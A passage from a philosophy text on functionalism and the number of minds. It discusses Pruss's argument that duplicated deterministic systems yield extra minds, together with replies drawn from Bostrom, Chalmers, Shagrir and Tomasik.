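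Functionalism may give the wrong number of minds even when there are only two. Pruss (2004), in *Functionalism and the Number of Minds*, supposes that a thinking system A has an exact copy, A\*, far away. He pairs each component of A with its double in A\* and treats the pair as a single component. A pair is in state s when both members are in s, and counts as broken if they ever differ. Both systems are deterministic and receive the same inputs, so the members never differ, and the pairs go through the same states as A in the same order. Functionalism holds that any system with the same functional organisation as a mind is a mind, so it implies that the pairs make up a third mind.

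Most of the conditions that keep a rock from implementing a mind do not block this argument. The map for the pairs is only a line or two longer than the map for A, the pairs occupy separate regions, and the strong conditionals hold because each member of a pair reliably does what the table requires. By the same reasoning, three copies make seven minds and ten copies make 1,023, because any selection of one or more copies implements a mind. An eleventh copy in pain would add more suffering minds than the first ten made together.

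A functionalist might reply that A stops being a separate mind because it is part of a larger one. But then A\* stops being one for the same reason, and only one mind is left. The functionalist might instead say that the larger system is not a mind because it contains smaller ones. Pruss responds with a case in which a tiny conscious creature takes over the job of one small component in somebody's brain. The second reply implies that this person no longer has a mind, but functionalists should say that the person still does.

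A more natural objection is that the pairs don't form one system, since nothing connects A with A\*. Pruss connects them by placing a watcher beside each pair, ready to blow up both systems if the pair's members ever differ. They never differ, so no watcher acts. He thinks it absurd that the watchers' plans could create a mind, or that the mind might vanish if a watcher fell asleep. But a functionalist who agrees with Bostrom that experiences depend on counterfactual connections already accepts something like this, since the insulation between the wires also does nothing during the run.

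Pruss also imagines an electronic mind in which every chip and wire is doubled, and the joints between the doubles are then cut one at a time until two separate systems remain. He sees no non-arbitrary way to say how many cuts turn one mind into two. He also denies that the second mind could partly exist, because it thinks either the same complete thoughts as the first or none at all. Bostrom, who addresses the same question, argues that a separate stretch of circuitry has its own experience once it is extensive enough, and separate for long enough, that it would have produced one if it had existed alone. When the separation is unreliable, he argues, there can be a fractional number of identical experiences. Someone who can make sense of one and a half identical pains can accept this answer, but must then decide how much the half pain matters morally.

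Pruss admits that his argument covers only deterministic systems. If a component moves at random to one of two states, the members of a pair will agree only about half the time, so the pair will no longer behave like the original. A functionalist could therefore avoid this argument by holding that every possible conscious mind involves some randomness, but Pruss sees no reason to think a mind requires it.

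### Rejecting a premise

Pruss takes the extra minds as a reason to abandon standard functionalism, just as Bishop concludes from the pixies that no functional account can explain conscious experience. The doctor's choice supports an argument of the same form. We are more certain that it matters whether the patient gets the painkiller than we are of any premise about implementation, so if those premises together imply that it doesn't matter, at least one of them is false. Tomasik avoids this implication by giving up the assumption that all interpretations count equally.

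The argument doesn't show which premise is false. Chalmers would deny that rocks implement the relevant computations, and if he is right, the doctor can ignore the bed and the window. But she would still need to know how many minds are in front of her, because Pruss's pairs meet Chalmers's conditions and Shagrir argues that a single device could implement two minds at once. Rejecting computational sufficiency would block both results, but the doctor would then need another way to tell which physical systems can be in pain.
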